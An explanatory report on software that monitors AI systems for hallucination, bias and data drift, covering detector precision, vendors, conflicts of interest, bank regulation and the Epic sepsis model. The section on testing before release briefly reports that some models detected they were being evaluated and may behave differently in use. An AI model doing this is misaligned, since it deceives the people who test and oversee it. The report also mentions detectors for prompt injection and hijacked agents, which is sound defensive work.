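# AI tools that audit and monitor other AI systems for hallucination, bias and data drift

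## What the tools measure and how their errors are counted

AI monitoring tools are programs that check the output of another AI system while it is in use. That system may be a customer-service chatbot, a program that ranks job applicants or a hospital model that scores patients for risk. Most tools look for one or more of three faults. A *hallucination* is an output that states something false or something its source text does not support. *Bias* is a difference in how the system treats groups of people. *Drift* is change over time, either in the system's inputs or in the right answer to a given input.

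Ordinary software monitoring tracks whether a service is up, how fast it responds and how many requests fail, so it misses hallucination, bias and data drift. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, that an AI system can stay available and return technically valid responses while the quality of those responses falls. For example, a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy produces no error message. Catching such failures requires a separate check, which is often an AI model too and makes mistakes of its own.

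### One answer, from log to alert

Suppose an insurer runs a chatbot, and a customer asks how much their policy pays for water damage. The software finds the relevant passage of the policy, which gives a limit of $5,000, and sends it to a language model with the question. The model replies that the limit is $10,000.

To catch this reply, someone at the insurer had to choose in advance what to measure, what to compare it with, and where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. Naveed and colleagues found that people still do much of this by hand. When the reply goes out, the tool logs it along with the question and the retrieved passage. If the tool does not save the passage, nobody can check later whether the reply matched it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about deployed AI in general, warning that information about failures and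 operating conditions may be lost for good if a company did not collect it from the start.

The company may next take a sample of replies to score, say one in ten, because scoring every reply takes money and computing time. If the water-damage reply isn't in the sample, nobody hears of it unless the customer complains. If it is sampled, it goes to a *detector*, a program that labels or scores a single output as faulty or sound. Some detectors are small trained classifiers, and others are judge models, which are language models prompted to grade another model's output. This detector compares the reply with the passage and returns a score of 0.91, where a higher score means the reply is more likely to be unsupported. The insurer had set its threshold at 0.7, so the tool flags the reply.

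Depending on the setup, the flag may alert an engineer, block the reply before the customer sees it, or only count toward the share of replies flagged that week on a dashboard, which has no effect until someone looks at it. A person usually has to read the log and work out whether the software fetched the wrong passage or the model misread the right one. The tools offer less help with this step. The sources in Naveed and colleagues' review reported difficulty locating the cause of a fault more often than any other problem, and automatic responses were mostly limited to blocking an output or retraining a model.

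The same review shows that the evidence for these tools is weak. Of 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled evaluations, and nine tested the monitoring in live use. Of the 50 sources on generative AI, which writes text, 33 were tool websites. A buyer may well find no published error rate for a particular detector.

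### What each check has to be compared with

*Ground truth* is the correct label for an output, usually set by people or by a later outcome. Hallucination, bias and data drift differ in what ground truth is needed to detect them and in when, if ever, it becomes available.

A detector can check the insurer's chatbot immediately because the source passage is available when the chatbot answers. Without such a passage, someone has to establish the facts first. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, describes doing this for abortion law across the US states. Metaxa's group compiled a data set of the laws, including their limits by week of pregnancy and their exceptions, and then compared thousands of chatbot answers with it. Accuracy averaged around 78%, but ranged from 44% for North Dakota to 99% for Vermont.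 This method takes a lot of work for one topic, and the data set goes out of date whenever a legislature changes the law.

A single rejected applicant can't show bias, so the check needs selection or error rates over many people and a record of each person's group. A company can compare selection rates as soon as it has made its decisions. One common measure, the impact ratio, divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Comparing error rates takes longer because someone has to find out which decisions were wrong.

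Whether an audit finds bias can depend on which measure it uses. COMPAS is a tool that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS had a higher rate of false alarms for Black defendants. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk in each group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) shows an auditing program confirming both claims, each under its own definition of fairness, so more data would not have resolved the disagreement.

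Drift comes in two forms, which require different data to detect. *Data drift* is a change in the inputs a deployed model receives, compared with a reference period. Detecting it requires no ground truth, only a statistic that measures the distance between old and new inputs. *Concept drift* is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If the insurer raises its water-damage limit to $10,000, customers will still ask the same question in the same words, so statistics on the inputs would not reveal that the correct answer has changed.

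Catching concept drift therefore requires correct labels, which often come late or never. For example, a bank that refuses a loan on a model's advice never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Practitioners reported similar problems, along with a lack of agreed baselines and thresholds, at workshops described in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Most tools therefore monitor substitutes, such as input drift. Only two of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed monitored concept drift, while input drift was among the most commonly monitored properties. Input drift can be harmless, however, and a model's answers can become wrong without it.

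### An answer can match its source and be false

Suppose the insurer did raise the limit, but nobody updated the stored passage. The reply of $10,000 is then true, and the detector was still right to flag it because it contradicts its source. If the chatbot had answered $5,000, the detector would have passed the answer and the customer would have received false information.

*Faithfulness* is how well an output agrees with the source text supplied to the model, whether or not the output is true. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes answers that are grounded in a source but incorrect, because the source is wrong, and answers that are correct but ungrounded. Faithfulness is easier to check than truth because the source is already in the log, but a high faithfulness score is not evidence that the source is reliable.

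The word "hallucination" covers both output that departs from a source text and output that is factually false. Machine translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the original text, and later writers widened it to false statements in general. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the resulting confusion. A model receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries would call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while someone who works on general question answering would call it correct.

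They propose fixing three things before scoring anything: the reference that determines what is true, the part of it available to the model, and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those settings. A claim that the reference cannot settle counts as unknown, not automatically as a hallucination. This definition is narrower than the common one in work on summaries, which includes any unsupported statement, so two honest vendors could report different rates for the same set of answers.

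The ranking of tools can depend on what counts as an error. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested programs that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. Which program came first depended on whether a real paper cited with the wrong details counts as a hallucination, and conferences have not agreed on that. Finer scoring helps somewhat. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) splits each answer into single claims and judges where each claim came from separately from whether it is correct. This distinguishes a model that misreads its source from one that makes things up, problems a company would fix in different ways.

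### Counting the detector's own mistakes

Say a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, and 200 of them contain a hallucination. The share of all outputs that are faulty is the *base rate*, here 2%. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of faulty outputs that it flags. At 80% sensitivity, it flags 160 of the 200 and misses 40. Its *specificity* is the share of sound outputs that it does not flag. At 95% specificity, it wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 sound answers.

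| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are in fact faulty: 160 out of 650, or about one in four. A reviewer who opens the flags one by one will find nothing wrong three times out of four, with a detector whose two headline figures are 80% and 95%. Sound answers outnumber faulty ones 49 to 1, and a small error rate on the large group produces more flags than a high success rate on the small one. In general,

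precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

A company with too many false alarms should therefore mainly look for better specificity. In the example, raising specificity from 95% to 99% would increase precision to 62%, while perfect sensitivity would increase it only to 29%.

Precision also changes with the base rate, even when the detector stays the same. If a fifth of the answers were faulty, this detector's flags would be right 80% of the time. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports that one detector's precision averaged 95.5% on two datasets in which at least 82% of the items were true cases. On a third dataset, in which 10.5% were true cases, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicts. If a vendor quotes precision from a test set in which half the items are hallucinations, customers will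 probably never see precision that high in use.

Real detectors can do much worse than the invented one. The programs that Kim and colleagues tested wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of genuine references. One language model caught 84% of the faulty references but also flagged 41% of the good ones. If 2% of references were faulty, 24 of every 25 of its flags would be false alarms. The best combination they tested caught 99% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of good ones. By the formula, only about one in three of its flags would be correct at the same 2% rate. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper limit on performance because they developed part of the combination alongside the test.

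False alarms also distort the dashboard. In the worked example, it shows 6.5% of answers flagged, although only 2% contain hallucinations. If hallucinations doubled to 4%, the flagged share would rise only to 8%, which a manager could mistake for noise. A company that knows its detector's sensitivity and false-alarm rate can correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then dividing by sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. Here, (6.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) gives 2%. But to measure sensitivity, someone has to read answers that the detector didn't flag. The 40 missed hallucinations are among 9,350 unflagged answers, so a reviewer would have to read about 234 answers, on average, to find one.

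Many detectors return a score, so their sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold for flagging an output. A lower threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by quoting the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random faulty output above a random sound one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so a detector with a good AUROC can still produce alerts that are nearly all wrong. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.879 for a detector of AI agents that attackers have taken over. With attacks at 2% of cases and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, the detector's precision was 7.6%, or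 about twelve false alerts for every true one. Precision ranged from 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary to 3.9% when all of them were difficult.

### Tests before release, monitoring and audits

Before releasing a system, a developer can *test* it under controlled conditions on a fixed set of inputs, often with known answers. Ground truth is available because the testers choose the questions, but real users ask other questions. Rao and colleagues add that a language model may answer the same input differently each time, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use.

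*Monitoring* measures the system after release, on the inputs it actually receives, and may run continuously. The deployer or developer normally does it, and many do little. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

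An *audit* is a systematic examination of a system against stated claims or standards, before or after release. It differs from other examinations in who carries it out. When a product team examines its own product, Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call the exercise an "evaluation" or "assurance". A company's own staff can inspect the model, its training data and its logs, while outside researchers can often only send inputs and record outputs. Financial auditors have more access, as Metaxa notes in the Penn Engineering interview, because the company under examination must hand over its records.

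According to Diakopoulos, an audit only produces information, and somebody else has to act on it. Metaxa's historical example fits that description. Airlines that competed with American Airlines noticed that its reservation system, SABRE, kept leaving their flights out of search results, and they compiled data on the pattern. The practice changed only after the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display bias".

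Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks if the model, the software around it or users' behaviour changes. They write about the developers of the most capable models, but the warning applies to any system that its owner keeps updating. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions no longer apply, with automatic monitoring between audits to detect when that happens.

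## Who sells monitoring and audit software, and who buys it

A company can build its own checks for its AI systems or buy them. *Observability platforms* record what an AI system did and score its outputs. *Governance platforms* keep a list of a company's AI systems and evidence that somebody examined them. *Filters*, which vendors often call guardrails, block a request or an answer while the system is running. In an *audit service*, outside specialists examine a system and write a report. Many vendors sell several of these together.

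### What each product checks

Langfuse is an observability platform. It records a *trace*, a log of each step between a user's question and the system's answer. Langfuse's *Hallucination detection for LLM apps* describes three ways to check the answer:

| Method | When it runs | Judge model? | Needs a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model on live traffic | In use, on a sample of traces | Yes | No |
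| Judge model in experiments | Usually before release | Yes | Yes |
| Plain code | In use, on every trace | No | No |

Langfuse supplies ready-made judge prompts for hallucination, relevance of the retrieved context, toxicity and helpfulness. The hallucination judge compares the reply with the question and context in the trace, so it measures faithfulness, not truth. A check written in plain code makes no model calls, so it can run on every trace. It could check that each dollar figure in a reply also appears in the passage, which would catch the insurance chatbot's $10,000 error.

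Other observability vendors also rely heavily on judge models. OpenLIT users choose one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral or another provider, and checks for hallucination, bias and toxicity are on by default. A bias check that evaluates one answer at a time may detect a stereotype, but buyers who need to compare selection rates will need a different tool.

LangWatch's *List of Evaluators* describes a wider mix of checks. When the right answer is known, LangWatch customers can require an exact match, compute BLEU, a measure of text similarity, or use a language model to check whether two differently worded answers agree. Exact matching would reject "ten thousand dollars" if the reference answer were "$10,000". A language model can identify the two as equivalent, but it also makes errors.

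ValidMind sells a governance platform. Its documentation includes a guide that follows US bank regulators' 2011 guidance on models. The guide starts with setting up an inventory of every model the bank uses, then covers development and use, validation (an independent check that a model works as intended), and governance. Keeping an inventory requires no judge model. The platform adds proof that a test took place and a record of who approved it, but neither shows whether the test was good.

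According to its listing on Microsoft's software marketplace, Openlayer offers filters that block *prompt injections* (instructions hidden in the input to hijack a model), data theft, and leaks of personal information or intellectual property. It also offers more than 100 ready-made tests for faults including hallucination and bias, but lists them under evaluation, separately from the filters. Openlayer doesn't specify in the listing which tests or filters use a judge model.

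It makes sense to be slower to block hallucinations than to count them, because false alarms in a filter make the chatbot worse, while those on a dashboard take up a reviewer's time. Used as a filter, the detector in the earlier worked example would withhold about three sound answers for every hallucination it stopped.

Audit services have no standard list of checks, since each contract specifies what the auditor examines. An audit of a hiring tool may need only selection rates calculated from counts, with no judge model. Other audits use the same software that companies buy for themselves, and consultancies have begun to sell it. In May 2026 Deloitte Canada became an authorised reseller of Arize AX, according to CRN's *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026). Arize AX runs automated checks for hallucination, toxicity and correctness, and monitors data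 drift. Deloitte Canada combines it with consulting to help clients put AI systems into use, which is a different service from auditing them. A consultancy that did both would have a commercial interest in the tool whose results it was reviewing.

### Banks were early buyers

Banks had reason to check their models long before they had chatbots. The main US document on this was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It defined *model risk* as the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. For example, a credit model might contain a mistake, or a bank might use a sound model in a market it wasn't built for.

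Their central principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people with a reason to look for a model's faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to have them fixed. In its summary of the guidance, the OCC (2011) divided validation into a review of whether the model's design is sound, continued monitoring, and analysis of outcomes. In outcomes analysis, a bank compares the model's predictions with what later happened, which can also reveal concept drift.

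Vendors could sell monitoring and audit software to banks that already had to show regulators they were doing this kind of work. When the monitoring company TruEra announced in 2024 that it was being sold, it listed Standard Chartered, KBC, Union Bank and Zurich Insurance among its customers.

The regulators withdrew the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. Its replacement, described in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), still covers validation and monitoring, including of models that banks buy from vendors. But the regulators expect it to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they left out generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. The guidance is also not enforceable, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that failure to follow it will not by itself bring supervisory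 criticism.

The old guidance did not easily fit chatbots either, because it defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates. A credit score is a quantitative estimate, but a chatbot's paragraph about overdraft fees is not obviously one. Still, the revision left banks without model guidance for the systems that many newer monitoring tools are built to check.

Regulators have since tried to fill the gap without writing new rules. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to formally ask banks for information about their use of AI, including generative systems and agents. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, published in June, notes that such a request imposes no obligations but can help agencies decide whether to act. In September the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions, documents and risk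 tiers that examiners may use when inspecting a bank's AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

The OCC (2026) followed with a framework for its own examiners, aimed mainly at generative AI and agents. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, following an executive order. The law firm Morrison Foerster dates the framework to 4 November in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework's 16 components include testing, documentation and performance monitoring. Examiners may consider whether a bank keeps a complete inventory and whether its monitoring can catch rare, harmful events as well as changes in the average. Governance and observability vendors sell these features. However, the framework creates no enforceable standard, and a bank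 can answer an examiner's questions using its own software or people and spreadsheets.

Banks face real but mild pressure to monitor their AI systems. An examiner may ask how a bank knows its chatbot works, and a bank with logs and test records will find it easier to answer. Openlayer markets its product to companies in this position, listing financial services, insurance, healthcare, telecommunications and utilities as its markets. AI statutes create further demand outside banking.

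Software engineers also buy these tools, often to find out why an application is malfunctioning rather than to satisfy a regulator. *Open-source LLM Observability* (2026), published by Orrick, the law firm that represented Langfuse in its sale, reports that Langfuse has more than 2,000 paying customers and that its users include 63 of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The figures show that the tool is widespread, but not how much of each company's AI it covers, because a large company counts as a user even if only one team uses it.

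### One estimate of the market

The research company Gartner estimated in *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (February 2026) that spending on AI governance would be $492 million in 2026 and more than $1 billion by 2030, which implies growth of at least 19% a year. The estimate appears to be for governance platforms, which Gartner describes as software that keeps an inventory of AI systems, manages risk and compliance, enforces policies while systems run, and collects evidence for auditors.

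Gartner publishes no method with its $492 million figure and doesn't specify whether it includes audit fees or the wages of a company's own staff. It also uses $1 billion for "total compliance spend" in one paragraph and for spending on AI governance in the next. The $492 million may exclude most spending on observability, since Gartner has a separate market guide for evaluation and observability platforms. LangChain, whose LangSmith product competes in that market, reached a valuation of $1.25 billion in 2025, according to CRN. Although a valuation measures something different from annual sales, and LangChain also sells development tools, the comparison suggests that $492 million is a poor guide to total spending on AI monitoring.

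Gartner also has a stake in the subject. It sells research to executives and technology providers, and the announcement directs clients to its guide to the governance market. It supports its case for buying a platform partly with a 2025 survey of 360 organisations, in which those with governance platforms were 3.4 times as likely to report high effectiveness in AI governance. Organisations that take governance seriously are presumably more likely to buy the software, so the survey can't show that the software made the difference. There seems to be no other estimate with a published method to check Gartner's figure against.

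### Larger companies are buying the tools

Several well-known tools no longer belong to independent companies. On 22 May 2024, Snowflake, which sells cloud data storage and analysis, announced an agreement to buy TruEra (Snowflake, 2024). On 5 May 2025, CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out computing power for AI, completed its purchase of Weights & Biases, which makes software for building AI models and applications (CoreWeave, 2025).

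Two more deals came early in 2026. The database company ClickHouse (2026) announced on 16 January that it had acquired Langfuse. On 9 March OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications before release, but the deal had not yet closed. Promptfoo had 23 employees. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that it had reached more than 350,000 developers and over a quarter of the Fortune 500.

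CRN also reports that Cisco acquired Galileo, another observability company, in April and planned to combine it with its Splunk monitoring software. Gartner expects more consolidation. It thinks a larger owner can give a start-up financial stability, but may also stifle innovation and leave customers with a product that no longer meets their needs.

### Who is checking whom

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises the clearest conflict of interest. OpenAI intends to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents, and to offer reports that help customers document their testing and meet compliance requirements. A company could then build an agent on Frontier, test it with OpenAI's software and show an auditor OpenAI's report. OpenAI earns money when customers use these agents, and it will also choose which tests run by default and how serious a failure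 must be before the report highlights it. Those choices can make the same agent look better or worse, even if no result is falsified.

Webster and D'Angelo answer that Promptfoo will remain open source and continue to support models from many providers. OpenAI also promised to keep developing the open-source version. This is a decent answer because outsiders can read the code, run the tests on OpenAI's models and keep using an older copy if they dislike a change. But it doesn't settle how the reports inside Frontier will work, and neither company promised in its announcement to open those reports to outside inspection.

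The founders also argue that joining OpenAI gives them access to research on how its models work and run, which will help teams catch weaknesses earlier. They may well be right, and an engineer trying to fix an agent should want the tool with the best access, whoever owns it. But a regulator or customer deciding whether to believe a test report has more reason to care who owns the tool.

Ownership by an infrastructure company is a milder problem, at least where the owner doesn't favour a particular model. CoreWeave pledged that Weights & Biases customers could continue to use any model and any infrastructure provider. Clemens, Marc and Max (2026), in *Langfuse joins ClickHouse*, promised that Langfuse would stay open source and that customers could still run it on their own machines. They argued that ClickHouse has every incentive to keep Langfuse reliable because Langfuse runs on ClickHouse's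 database. A database company also gains when customers log more, which gives it little reason to hide faults.

Snowflake's position is closer to OpenAI's because it sells its own generative AI services. TruEra's founders wrote that customers needed to know whether applications built with those services were accurate and free of hallucinations and unfair bias, and that TruEra's software would show this. Snowflake would then own both the services and the software for checking them. TruEra's founders, unlike Langfuse's, made no promise in their announcement about customers who use other platforms.

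Promises of compatibility mostly address customers' worries about being locked in to one supplier, and do less about the risk of lenient grading. A customer can reduce that risk by choosing a judge model from a different developer, as OpenLIT allows, or by having people re-read a sample of the answers the tool passed.

Hiring an outside auditor doesn't remove the conflict, because the audited company usually pays. It can choose the auditor, limit what the auditor examines and hire a different one next time if it dislikes the result. There are similar doubts about tests of the most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

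An audit can still be sound when the client pays for it. Companies pay their financial auditors too, though those auditors have better access to records. The 2011 bank guidance offers a more useful test than who paid. The regulators wrote that people have stronger incentives to challenge a model when they are separate from its developers and when their pay supports the work. They also warned that people who use a model are less likely to question results that favour them. A manager whose budget depends on savings from a chatbot is in that position when choosing how strictly to monitor it, even if the monitoring company is wholly independent.

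## Data drift: a hospital sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients are more likely to survive it if treatment starts early. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates which hospital patients are at risk. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes the model uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and staff receive an alert if the score reaches a threshold. Below, "alert" means this warning about a patient, and "alarm" means a warning from monitoring software that the model's inputs or accuracy have changed.

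### The first outside test

Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, tested the model on the hospital's own records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. They published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With the alert threshold at 6, it flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. A warning helps most when a patient has not received antibiotics in good time, which was true of only 183 of the 843 cases the model caught.

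Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The Michigan team replied that Epic's own analysis used a different ground truth but wasn't wrong. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the team calls Epic's definition of sepsis, which relies on billing codes alone, imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

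The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one possible reason for its poor results elsewhere. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a model that uses those orders will tend to flag patients whose doctors already suspect one.

### Michigan turns the alerts off

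In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, Michigan paused the sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. From the third week before the first COVID-19 case to the third week after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

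Part of the explanation is that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even a perfect model would flag a larger share of them. This is data drift because the distribution of inputs, written P(x) in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, had changed.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a second change, in which the pandemic "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". A fever that would once have pointed to a bacterial infection could now come from the coronavirus. This is concept drift, a change in P(y|x), the probability of an outcome y given the inputs x.

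The chair of the committee that turned the model off co-wrote the letter, so the account is first-hand. The alerts certainly multiplied, but it is less clear whether a larger share of them were wrong, because the letter contains no figures on fever and sepsis, and Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy.

### Comparing two windows of data

Drift detection starts with choosing a *reference window*, a past period that represents normal conditions, and a current window to compare with it. The choice affects what counts as drift. Winter flu will look like drift if the reference is summer, and a slow change may never show up if the reference is always last month. The model may also have performed poorly during the reference window. A detector set up at Michigan before the pandemic would have taken its baseline from a period when the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

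The second step is to measure how far apart the two windows are. Many companies use the *population stability index*. They sort the records into bins, such as low, medium and high risk, and calculate

index = sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a/e),

where e is a bin's share of records in the reference window and a is its share in the current one. Suppose a hospital's patients move from 50%, 30% and 20% in the three bins to 40%, 30% and 30%.

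| Risk bin | Reference share (e) | Current share (a) | (a − e) × ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

The third step is to set a threshold. By convention, an index above 0.1 raises an alarm, so 0.063 does not, even though the high-risk group has grown by half. If the model alerts on everyone in that group, nurses will receive 50% more alerts while the drift dashboard shows nothing unusual.

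The pandemic figures allow a rough test of the index, with patients sorted into two bins, those with an alert and those without. Using the third week before the first COVID-19 case as the reference, the index is about 0.03 in the third week of the pandemic, 0.10 in the fourth and 0.14 in the fifth. It would have crossed the threshold in the fourth week, about when Michigan paused the alerts, so monitoring it would have been no faster than relying on the nurses. This calculation pools 24 hospitals and ignores changes within each bin, so an index based on the full range of scores at one hospital might have risen sooner.

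With few patients, the index can also trigger false alarms by chance. With ten bins and 100 patients in each window, random variation alone produces an average index of about 0.18, well above the alarm threshold.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* requires no bins. For every possible value of a variable, such as age, it takes the share of patients at or below that value in each window. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two shares. At the usual 5% significance level, the test raises an alarm when

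D > 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m),

where n and m are the numbers of records in the two windows. With 500 records in each, the gap must exceed 8.6 percentage points. With 100,000 in each, 0.6 points is enough. If the share of patients aged 50 or under rose from 50% to 50.7%, the test would raise an alarm, although hardly any model would be less accurate as a result. The stability index for the same change, using two bins, is about 0.0002.

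On the pandemic figures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm in the third week, a week earlier than the stability index. The share of patients with an alert had moved by 5.8 points by then, and with one average day's patients in each window, a gap of 2.1 points is enough for an alarm. But a hospital that applied the test to 20 inputs would expect about one false alarm per round even if nothing had changed. With enough data, the test would also find a difference between nearly any two windows. A hospital could choose a better threshold by running the detector on past years and checking which alarms coincided with worse predictions.

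### Concept drift can leave the inputs unchanged

Suppose 1,000 patients with a fever arrive each month and the model flags them all. At first, 200 of them have sepsis. Later, a virus becomes the usual cause of fever and only 50 have sepsis, so the model's precision falls from 20% to 5%.

If the patients' recorded ages, temperatures and test results are distributed as before, a equals e in every bin. The logarithm of their ratio is then zero, and so is the stability index. The two curves that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares are identical, so D is zero too. Real samples would add random noise, but no signal. Running the statistics on the model's scores wouldn't help, because a model that nobody has retrained gives the same score to the same record. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) lists stable scores despite concept drift as the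 case that both statistics fail to detect.

In practice, concept drift often comes with some change in the inputs, as it did in 2020. An input alarm may then lead someone to discover the drift, but the size of the alarm doesn't show how large the problem is. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a simulated classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors that worked without outcomes gave a reliable signal. They raised scattered alarms, including some before the drift began.

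### Waiting for outcomes

The fourth step is to find out what happened to the patients and compare it with the predictions. How long this takes depends on the outcome. Sepsis usually appears within hours of arrival, but a prediction of death within 14 days takes two weeks to check. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* includes a monitor that raised an alarm once measured precision had fallen by more than 5%. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm came soon after the decline began. A one-week wait for outcomes delayed the alarm by several rounds of data, each lasting 1.7 days. With waits of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm never came within the simulated period.

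Even when outcomes are recorded promptly, there may be too few to quickly detect a decline in the model's performance. Michigan recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in the four months that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, or about 79 a week. If the model catches 60% of cases, a weekly estimate of its sensitivity has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A measured fall to 50% could therefore be due to chance, and a smaller hospital would need even longer to collect enough cases to tell.

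When doctors prevent sepsis in a patient the model flagged, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. For example, the model might flag 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without intervention. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent half of those cases, only 20 of the flagged patients develop sepsis. The model's measured precision is then 20%, although 40 of its warnings were correct. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this bias grows as a model gets better at improving patients' outcomes.

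Looking only at untreated patients doesn't solve the problem, because they are mostly the ones the model rated low-risk. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) warn in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that a monitor that ignores the effect of treatment may raise more false alarms. They also used simulations to study how trusting a model too much can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated. If doctors treat nearly everyone the model flags, few untreated high-risk patients remain to test its predictions on.

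Acting on alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis-3, a standard research definition, counts a patient as a case only if there are signs of organ dysfunction and staff have taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which can turn a borderline patient into a recorded case and make the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures, though they found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the hospitals switched to the new version. A hospital that measures accuracy while staff are acting on the alerts therefore can't assume that its figure is too high or too low.

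One remedy is to hide the model's scores for randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy only on those patients. This gives a sound estimate, but once doctors rely on the model, withholding its warnings may put those patients at risk. A hospital can more easily defend running the model in *silent mode*, where no clinician sees its scores, before anyone depends on it.

### The second version

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaced the original weighted formula with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

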